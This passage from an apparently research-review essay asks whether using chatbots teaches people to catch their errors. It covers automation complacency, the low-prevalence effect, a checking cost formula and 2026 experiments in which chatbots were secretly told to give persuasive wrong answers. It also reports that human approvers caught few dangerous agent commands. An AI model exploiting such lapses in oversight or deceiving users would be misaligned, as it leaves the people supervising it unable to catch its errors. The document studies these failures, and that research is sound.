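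The difference may be smaller in practice. Mindspark selects what a student works on next, while chatbot users choose what to ask, and most people ask for the thing they need. The Romanian families didn't install the lessons available to them. The Lima children had manuals, training and links to Khan Academy, but their computer logs still showed more use for entertainment than for learning. A chatbot that could teach people to check its work won't do so unless they ask it to or the company makes that the default. Mindspark's makers also know the right answers to its exercises, whereas a chatbot can give a wrong answer and explain it fluently.

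The comparison is also limited because nearly all these trials studied children, most of them poor. Adults who use an assistant at work may have more reason to care whether it is right. The one experiment with older students that Fairlie and Robinson describe found that free computers had small positive effects on the education of 286 low-income community college students. But Peru's teachers, who were adults with training and four years of access, didn't improve.

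Perhaps the best remaining argument for access is that its benefits take time to appear. Cueto and colleagues contrast their results with a study by Lakdawala and colleagues (2023) of Peruvian primary schools that got internet connections. Scores rose by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations after one year and by 0.06 to 0.11 after five, possibly because schools gradually learned how to use the connection. That study tracked schools before and after they were connected and did not assign connections at random, so other changes may explain part of the growth. If the growth is real, it looks more like institutions learning than individuals learning by themselves.

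Chatbots have spread so fast that it would now be much harder to learn from a lottery for access. Suppose 60% of adults in a country already use an assistant regularly, and winning a paid account in a government lottery raises that to 70%. If regular use improved error detection by 0.2 standard deviations, the winners would on average be only 0.02 standard deviations better than the losers (0.10 × 0.2). A trial would need nearly 40,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The California experiment had a mild version of this problem, since a quarter of the comparison students had acquired a computer by the end of the year. A trial that gives everyone the same assistant and randomly assigns some of them to a course in checking it would need far fewer people, because nearly everyone assigned to the course could be made to take it.

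## Why do people stop checking machines that are usually right?

Unlike laptop users, pilots and the operators of power stations and chemical plants have for decades had to supervise equipment that nearly always works, and step in when the machines fail. Psychologists who studied this work found that people often miss the rare failures, even when they know the machine is imperfect. Laziness explains little of this, and most of the reasons apply to chatbots too.

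### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in process plants, where a control system runs the process and an operator watches for trouble. Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, which often means monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge doubted that anyone could do the monitoring, because research on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore need alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working, and operators don't closely watch equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Having them log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

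Automation can also hide a fault. If a slow leak lowers the pressure in a tank, for example, the controller compensates, and the gauge looks normal until the controller can no longer keep up. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but a chatbot can invent a legal precedent and describe it in the same even tone it uses for real ones.

Like those who think people learn through use, Bainbridge argued that operators develop a working knowledge of a plant only through use and feedback, and that people forget most of what they learn in a classroom unless they practice it. But Bainbridge meant practice at running the plant by hand, which automation takes away. The most successful automated systems rarely need anyone to intervene, so their operators get the least practice and may need the most training.

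*Ironies of Automation* argues from engineering experience and other people's studies, and reports no experiment of its own. But a later review with case studies from three fields, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, concluded that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

NASA's system for reporting aviation incidents had a category for complacency in the 1970s, but experimental evidence came only in the early 1990s. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three jobs to do at once in a simple flight simulation: keep a moving target centred with a joystick, pump fuel between tanks, and supervise an automated system that monitored four gauges. The automation corrected most of the 16 malfunctions that occurred every ten minutes. When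 it missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

For half the participants, the automation's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for some and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the others. For the other half, reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told all participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

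People whose automation kept changing caught an average of 82% of its failures, compared with 33% for people whose automation stayed the same, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. The first group was soon catching more than 80%, while the second did not improve with time. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a view of a device when they first use it and stop revising that view if the device always behaves the same way.

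Surprisingly, among people with steady automation, those whose system caught 56% of malfunctions did no better than those whose system caught 87.5%. Each group had only about six people, so the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. But if the result is right, a machine doesn't have to be very reliable to make people complacent, as long as it is predictable.

This experiment is also an early test of whether use teaches oversight. Much like chatbot users, the people with the less reliable steady automation got feedback only on their successes. When they caught a failure, the gauge returned to its centre at once, but a missed failure disappeared after ten seconds without any sign that they had missed it. Even after 70 failures in the first 100 minutes, they had not learned to watch the gauges. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The group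 that was used to steady automation improved but still did worse than the other group.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is a fuller account of this research. It covers 40 people and reports that the difference between automation with constant reliability and automation with changing reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to watch, however, they detected failures very well whether or not the automation's reliability changed. Complacency in these experiments therefore looks like a decision about where to direct limited attention. People who ask a chatbot for help are usually trying to get other work done, so their situation is closer to the version with three tasks.

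### Missed warnings and bad instructions

People using automation make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Skitka measured both kinds of error in research published in a journal in 1999 and also reported to NASA in *Automation*.

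Eighty undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights with 100 events in total, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that was supposed to announce each event and the button to press, but it missed six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. These students knew that the aid was imperfect and that their gauges and other instruments were always accurate, so they could have caught every error by checking the instruments.

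| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid made students more than ten times as likely to miss the unannounced events, which students without it almost never missed. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none. Yet the students with the aid scored higher overall, because the aid was right about the other 88 events. Someone who followed every instruction without error and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88, almost exactly these students' average.

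The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in its instructions, but their average guesses were about 81% and 82%. They still relied on it too much, which suggests that surveys asking people how far they trust AI may be a poor guide to whether they check it. These were students earning course credit, and mistakes in the simulator had no consequences for them, so professionals might have looked at the gauges more often.

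### Trust and attention

Researchers have often explained reliance by trust. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. People need trust because they can't fully understand a complex system and have to rely on an overall impression. Lee and See argued that this impression rests on what the system has done so far, how it works, and what its designers meant it to do. Few chatbot users know much about how a language model works, so they depend heavily on its past performance, or at least the part they noticed.

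Lee and See also wanted trust to rise and fall as much as the machine's reliability does (*resolution*) and to attach to particular functions and occasions (*specificity*). Suppose an assistant is right 99% of the time about spelling and 60% of the time about local planning rules. A user who expects 90% on both might be about right overall, depending on what they ask, but will waste time checking the spelling and may act on wrong planning advice.

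Trust and use also affect each other. People who distrust a system stop using it and never find out if it has improved. People who trust it too much keep using it and could discover their mistake, but they may not, because once they stop checking the system they don't see the failures that would reduce their trust.

Trust alone can't explain why Skitka's students obeyed an aid they underrated. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) better explains this by treating complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. The students had to look away from the joystick task to check a gauge, however little they trusted the aid.

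Their review of the experiments found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, though training that includes deliberate machine failures has had some success. This is strong evidence against the idea that people learn to oversee machines just by working with them. But most of the experiments lasted hours and involved a single specialised aid, so they don't show what years of using a chatbot for many purposes would do.

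### Rare errors are easier to miss

People who do check may still check badly if errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% of them when only one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Experience does not seem to remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and describes the effect as particularly stubborn. The targets these professionals look for are also rarer than those in most experiments. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks contain a target.

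Detection can get much worse when targets are rare. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice recognising the rarest items, which may explain some of the difference.

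People stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Eye-tracking research summarised in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* shows that searchers look at fewer objects in each image. They also need stronger evidence before they report a target. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that false alarms usually fall along with correct detections. In signal detection terms, people's criterion for reporting a target has shifted, even if their sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, is unchanged.

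Some of this shift is what an ideal observer would do. Someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should report a target only when the evidence favours one by a ratio of at least

β = (1 − *p*) / *p*

where *p* is the share of cases that contain a target. If half of them do, β is 1 and any evidence in favour is enough. If 2% do, β is 49. For a person with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2, moving the criterion this far cuts the share of targets found from 84% to 17%, and the share of false alarms from 16% to 0.2%. This person's eyesight and knowledge haven't changed at all. But the calculation assumes that a miss is no worse than a false alarm. If a miss did 49 times as much damage, the ideal criterion would return to where it was when half the cases had a target.

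A few results are more encouraging. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to hasty responses, which people correct when given the chance. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no extra misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

However, attempts to remove the effect have mostly had little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. Rewards help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards made people faster and more accurate at finding rare targets, but rarity had a stronger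 effect than rewards when the two conflicted.

Approving an AI agent's actions one by one is fairly similar to screening baggage, because nearly all the actions are harmless. Looking for false sentences is less similar. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which the company published to justify a product change, reports that 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were asked to approve. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users.

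### When checking pays

Whether someone ought to check an answer depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *s* the chance that a check would find the error, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a check, the person pays *c* and still suffers the loss from errors that the check fails to find, which is *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L* on average. Checking therefore pays when

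*c* + *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L* < *p* × *L*

which simplifies to

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and finds half of all errors, and an error that slips through takes an hour to fix. Checking then saves time only if more than 10% of answers are wrong, because 0.10 × 0.5 × 60 = 3. As an assistant improves from 20% wrong to 2% wrong, a sensible user stops checking. If an error would take 1,000 minutes to fix instead, checking saves time until the error rate falls below 0.6%, so it is still worthwhile at 2%.

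| Share of answers that are wrong | Minutes a check saves on average, if an error costs 60 | Minutes a check saves on average, if an error costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 100 |
| 10% | 3 | 50 |
| 2% | 0.6 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 2.5 |

(The check costs 3 minutes, so it is worth making only where the figure is above 3.)

The user's skill matters as much as the size of the loss. Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and a missed error wastes an hour. Someone who would find 90% of errors saves time on average by checking, as long as the error rate is above about 5.6%. Someone who would find only 5% of them never does, even if every answer is wrong, because each check saves at most 3 minutes on average. Beginners, who would learn the most from practising, therefore have the least reason to check. The low-prevalence effect makes this worse, because the share of errors people find (*s*) tends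 to fall as the error rate (*p*) falls. If *s* dropped from 0.5 to 0.25, the error rate above which checking saves time would double.

The formula leaves out some drawbacks of checking. A check can lead someone to reject a correct answer, and it takes attention from other work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

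### The objection that people are right to stop

If checking stops being worthwhile as machines improve, much of what psychologists call complacency may be good sense. Skitka's students scored better with the aid despite the errors it caused. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that researchers can't call an operator complacent just for missing a failure. They have to show that the operator looked less often than an ideal one would have. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein warns against unverified chatbot answers but concedes that checking every answer can easily take longer than producing it.

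This objection is right about many everyday uses. Nobody needs to verify a suggested birthday message, and people who checked everything would lose most of the benefit of using assistants. But the objection supports checking less only where the average error rate and the average loss apply to the case at hand, and they often don't.

Errors can cluster in certain subjects. Suppose 95% of someone's questions are on subjects where the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, and 5% are on difficult subjects where it is wrong 21% of the time. The overall error rate is 2%, and at that rate, checking every answer for mistakes that each waste an hour takes more time than it saves. On the difficult subjects, however, a 3-minute check saves 6.3 minutes on average. It is best to check only those answers, but someone can do that only if they know which subjects are difficult.

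*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google researchers released in November 2026, tested 18 models on 544 easy questions. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a user who knew this could concentrate on checking answers about pictures. Many of those would be quick to check. One question, for example, asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and counting them takes a few seconds. If a check takes six seconds, finds 90% of errors and saves an hour for each error found, it saves time overall at any error rate above about 0.2%.

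The same models were also inconsistent. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and when Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right on every variant and every repeated try, the top five averaged only 85.8%. Someone who gets a correct answer about one photograph may therefore be wrong to conclude that the assistant can read photographs. The researchers built the benchmark from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so errors on ordinary questions of similar difficulty are probably rarer than these figures suggest.

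Losses from wrong answers also vary, which an average doesn't show. Suppose a person would lose 10 minutes from a wrong answer to each of 99 questions and 10,000 minutes from a wrong answer to one more, perhaps because it concerns a visa deadline. The average loss is about 110 minutes, so at a 2% error rate checking every answer takes more time than it saves. But checking the visa answer takes 3 minutes and saves 100 on average. People can often recognise such questions without knowing anything about AI, so the size of the possible loss is an easier guide to when to check than the chance of error.

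Systematic errors are a harder problem because the person deciding whether to check bears only part of the loss. If an assistant gives 10,000 people the same wrong answer about a benefit claim, one person who checks it and reports the mistake could spare the other 9,999. If checking takes 3 minutes, it might be worth far more than that time to the group but less to any one member, so each could reasonably leave it to somebody else. Similarly, a worker who forwards an unchecked report to a client shifts some of the loss from any errors to the client.

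The formula also treats *p* as known, although users can estimate it only from the errors they notice. A check may be worth making to learn how often the assistant is wrong, even when the chance of catching a mistake doesn't justify the effort. Suppose an update raises the error rate in some subject from 2% to 20%. Someone who checks one in ten answers on that subject, and finds half the errors in those, would go from catching one error per 1,000 answers to one per 100. Someone who had sensibly stopped checking would learn of the change only when a mistake did visible damage.

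## How well do people catch a chatbot's mistakes?

In several experiments published in 2026, researchers could count how many of a chatbot's mistakes people caught because they had chosen its answers beforehand or used questions that experts had already settled. People often gave up right answers for wrong ones. But in most of the studies they still did better with a chatbot than without one, because its right answers corrected more errors than its wrong answers caused.

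### Puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people attempted puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

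In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone, and another 238 worked on them with access to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation. People chose how much to consult it and typed in their own final answers.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, although they consulted it on only about half the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

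The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people tend to reach by themselves. Some of those who followed it would have made the same mistake anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure. People rejected 20.2% of wrong advice and 7.3% of right advice, which corresponds to a signal detection sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.6. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they seldom rejected either.

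Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though half the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident than the rest.

In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid half the participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback, and followed slightly more of the right advice, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. Sensitivity rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

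That is a large improvement, but they still followed more than half of the wrong advice. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it is unclear which of them helped. Some of the improvement probably came from people working harder on the puzzles themselves. On one puzzle where nobody had a chatbot, the paid group was right 64.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the other group. People did worse when they were hurried. In an experiment with a 30-second limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 12.1% of the puzzles it got wrong, compared with 20.4% for similar users with no limit.

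### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who doesn't know an answer can avoid a mistake by declining to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on whether a chatbot makes people less willing to do so. Everyone was asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave any of them unanswered. Some people, chosen at random, could get answers from the model Step 3.5 Flash, which was almost always wrong about these details.

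In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The last three experiments also measured accuracy. Among people who had no money at stake, those without the chatbot answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and those with it 9.2%. So people with the chatbot not only guessed wrong where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", but also missed about two-thirds of the questions they would have got right without it. One experiment also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 30 and accuracy 28% without the chatbot, compared with 76 and 10% with it.

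Paying people for accuracy helped only partly. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they had a better than even chance of being right. In the experiment that reminded them of this rule before every question, paid chatbot users asked for its advice 4.5 times in six questions, compared with 5.3 times for unpaid users. They answered 16% of the questions correctly instead of 11%, and declined 8% instead of 2%. But people offered the same money without a chatbot declined 41%. At those rates, the paid chatbot users would lose an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, and the people without a chatbot about 3 cents.

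In the last experiment, people saw the advice without asking for it, as they do with AI summaries in search engines. Their accuracy was 7% without money at stake and 14% with it, compared with 27% for people who saw no advice.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That doesn't quite follow, since the participants didn't know it was wrong. Someone whose usual chatbot answers most film questions correctly has a good reason to repeat what it says. When the researchers put the six questions to three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), all three failed on the hardest question but were often right about the others. The participants' high confidence is harder to defend, as is the fact that 10 cents was enough to make them more careful. The researchers acknowledge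 that nobody has tested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the advice is usually right.

### Professionals with a chatbot

People answering trivia for a small fee may not care much about being right, and they have no special knowledge of the subject. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits. The caseworkers had about four years of experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food-stamp rules. The researchers based the questions on common mistakes recorded in official audit data.

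Of the 125 caseworkers, 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers without suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly, and those with suggestions did 21 percentage points better on average. The gain was 8 points when the chatbot was 53% to 73% accurate and 27 points when it was 96% to 100% accurate.

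Wrong suggestions still lowered accuracy considerably. On the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% without any suggestion, 73% after a right one and about 20% after a wrong one. The drop was largest on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the unassisted caseworkers got right. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy on these by about two-thirds, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain because only four of the 35 questions were easy.

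The caseworkers also could barely tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between their estimates and its actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and that share didn't differ significantly between good chatbots and bad ones. As a result, they rejected correct suggestions as well as accepting wrong ones. Even caseworkers whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

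The caseworkers may not have been reading closely, since 37% failed a demanding attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because caseworkers also have many demands on their attention at work.

In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the assistant, CORA, made its own mistakes rather than ones planted by the researchers. After seeing CORA's advice, the physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 of their right ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 did better with CORA than without it and only one did worse.

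The table roughly compares how many right answers people kept despite wrong advice in the four studies. For the physicians, it counts only the 48 cases in which they were right at first and CORA was wrong.

| Task | Right without advice | Right when the advice was wrong | Share of right answers that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film details, no money at stake | 27.5% | 9.2% | 33% |
| Puzzles, first experiment | 45.8% | 31.5% | 69% |
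| Food-stamp rules | 38% | 20% | 53% |
| Dermatology | 48 of 48 cases | 31 of 48 cases | 65% |

The figure for the puzzles overstates how well people catch the chatbot's mistakes, because they didn't consult it on nearly half of the puzzles and so never saw many of its wrong answers. Across all three puzzle experiments, when people did consult it and it was wrong, they answered correctly only 19.7% of the time. In another 7.1% of these cases, they rejected its answer but gave a different wrong one.

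### Which cues mislead and which help

Most users can't look up every answer, so they judge by cues such as how an answer reads or whether it cites a source. Citations can mislead people because they are usually a good sign. In the dermatology study, CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the physicians rating its citations thought at least one supported its answer, and 65.8% when they didn't. A physician who relied on this cue would be right most of the time, but would have little protection when a citation seemed to support a mistake. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and Chanda and colleagues found that physicians didn't reliably notice the difference. They also cite research in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's trust in a chatbot's answers.

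Fluency and length are worse cues, because a chatbot can write a long, polished answer whether or not it is right. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that users mistake both for accuracy. A confident tone probably misleads people in the same way. In Shaw and Nave's study, the chatbot gave its wrong answers confidently and with reasons. But neither they nor Marcoccia and colleagues compared confident answers with hesitant ones, so their results don't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of having any answer at hand.

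People's own confidence is only slightly more useful. In Shaw and Nave's experiment with payment and feedback, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. But an answer that someone rated 10 points higher in confidence had 22% higher odds of being right.

Asking the chatbot a follow-up question may not help much either. Liu and colleagues gave 77 people three everyday tasks to do with a chatbot: ranking items by usefulness for survival, summarising an article and planning a trip. The researchers planted plausible false information in the chatbot's answers and recorded every click, keypress and paste. Among the people who let the most false information into their final work, some had hesitated and questioned the chatbot, then accepted its reply, even though a chatbot's defence of its own answer isn't an independent check on whether that answer is true.

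People who caught more of the errors tended to read the task carefully before starting and to edit what they pasted, while those who caught fewer often skipped the instructions and copied whole sections at once. This doesn't prove that reading the task first helps people catch errors, because careful people may simply do both.

The evidence is mixed on whether prior knowledge helps people catch a chatbot's mistakes, even though people who know the answer can compare it with the chatbot's. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the odds of following wrong advice were about a quarter as high for people who scored one standard deviation higher on a short reasoning test, and about 3.5 times as high for people who trusted AI one standard deviation more. But the caseworkers' years of experience were only weakly related to their scores, and wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy most on the questions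 they were most likely to know. Knowledge may protect people only if they use it before they accept the chatbot's answer.

That is a reason to have people write down their own answer before they see the advice. The physicians were the only group in the table who had to do this, and they kept nearly two-thirds of their right answers. But they were experts working in their own field, so comparing them with the other groups gives only weak evidence that answering first helps. A proper test would randomly assign people to answer before or after seeing the advice, as Trattner's fact-checking protocol proposes. Expertise and training together don't reliably prevent mistakes either. Chanda and colleagues mention a trial in which flawed suggestions reduced the accuracy of physicians who had AI-literacy training.

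### What people do with errors they have seen

Catching an error helps in future only if it changes how a person uses the tool. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether it does by showing people the errors instead of asking them to find them. They had 577 American adults watch an AI tool make ten attempts at drawing a diagram from a written description. The tool failed once, three times or five times, and its failures were all on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

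Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The bidding rules gave them reason to bid exactly what they thought that chance was worth. The average bid fell only a little as errors increased, from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who didn't mind risk and expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. But participants had to write their own descriptions, so they may have expected different results.

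Anthis and colleagues had predicted that failures on simple diagrams would put people off more than failures on hard ones, since a tool that fails at easy things is hard to predict. Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The margin of error was about 2 cents in either direction, so the true difference could still be as large as the effect of seeing two more failures. On a separate questionnaire, people expected AI to be less useful after easy failures than after hard ones.

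If people treat all failures alike, they will learn to use a tool less without learning where to doubt it. Knowing where to doubt AI systems is important because they can fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at tasks that people find hard. Ten demonstrations in one sitting are also weak evidence of what people learn over many encounters. Studying that requires repeated-interaction experiments such as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026).

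### Planted errors and everyday harm

In several of these experiments, errors were far more common than they are in current chatbots. The chatbot got nearly every film question and about half the puzzles wrong, and the worst version the caseworkers saw was wrong 47% of the time. Experiments like these can show how people respond to a wrong answer, but the harm in everyday life also depends on how often people get one.

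The same studies can be used to estimate how accurate a chatbot has to be before it does more good than harm. On the 35 food-stamp questions, a right suggestion raised accuracy by 35 points and a wrong one lowered it by 18. If *q* is the share of suggestions that are right, the chatbot helps on average when

35 × *q* > 18 × (1 − *q*)

which is true whenever *q* is above about 34%. The same calculation for Shaw and Nave's first experiment gives about 36%. With a chatbot that was right half the time, their participants solved about 51% of the puzzles, more than the 46% that people solved alone. These estimates assume that people would treat advice the same way whatever the chatbot's accuracy. That seems roughly true of the caseworkers, who didn't follow accurate chatbots noticeably more than inaccurate ones. The film experiments are the exception to the pattern of net gains, but with advice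 that was almost never right, they could hardly have found one.

The physicians' results are closer to ordinary use because CORA made its own errors and was wrong only 12.5% of the time. For every 100 decisions, physicians corrected about 15 wrong answers and abandoned about three right ones. The net gain is clear, but the results also show that people give up right answers even when nobody has planted the mistakes.

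But counting answers treats every mistake as equally serious. A family might give up on food stamps because a caseworker wrongly told them they don't qualify. Suppose a chatbot does ten times as much harm when it changes a caseworker's right answer to a wrong one as it does good when it changes a wrong answer to a right one. It would then have to be right about 84% of the time to be worth using on these questions. Gosciak and colleagues also tested a real chatbot, which a company called Nava had built for Los Angeles caseworkers. It was right on 85% of the multiple-choice questions, but on only 76% of the 89 they also asked in open-ended form, which is closer to how a caseworker would ask.

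High error rates in the experiments may have made people look better at catching mistakes than they would be in everyday use. If the low-prevalence effect applies to chatbots, people will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But participants had little to lose (at most 60 cents in the film experiments), and the experiments with money at stake suggest that people are more careful when they have a reason to be. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

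In tests of live products, errors are less common than in most of these experiments, but common enough to matter on some subjects. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers that seven AI products gave to common voter questions before the American midterm elections. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of NPR's report on the test, reports that in October 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline.

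The products differed widely in accuracy on voting questions. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to Bot Mutiny. The nonprofit that commissioned the test found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. These differences matter more when users can't tell which products are reliable, and the caseworkers couldn't, even after 45 questions.

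Other tests give different rates, partly because they count different things. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found problems in 29% of answers to general election questions in English, but more than half of these were incomplete or unclear. It classed 6% as inaccurate and 6% as outdated. In a Forum AI study covered by Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The States United Democracy Center found the answers it checked technically accurate though often incomplete. All these tests were about elections, where rules vary by state and change often, so the rates are probably higher than for everyday questions overall.

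Together, these rates and the experiments give a very rough estimate of the harm. If voters accepted misleading answers as often as Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong ones, about 80% of the time, then 4.7% of questions about how to vote (5.9% × 0.8) would leave the voter misled. That is 47,000 of every million people who ask one question each. The true number could be much lower, because voters can check a deadline on an official website in a minute and because the average counts every product equally, even though people use some more than others.

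Some of those voters would also have been misinformed without a chatbot. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher whose students did that well with an ordinary search engine would be "ecstatic". To estimate the net harm, researchers would have to randomly assign voters to use a chatbot or a search engine, then test what they believed about how and when to vote.

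## Does experience with chatbots make trust more accurate?

People who accept most of a chatbot's wrong answers in one sitting might still improve with practice. If access teaches oversight, they should come to rely more on an assistant that is consistently right and less on one that is consistently wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this most directly in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, running four experiments in which people talked to the same assistant five times.

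### Five conversations with the same assistant

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of these questions, one at a time, with an AI model. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for, true or false, and to be as persuasive as possible. After each conversation of up to five minutes, participants answered the question again.

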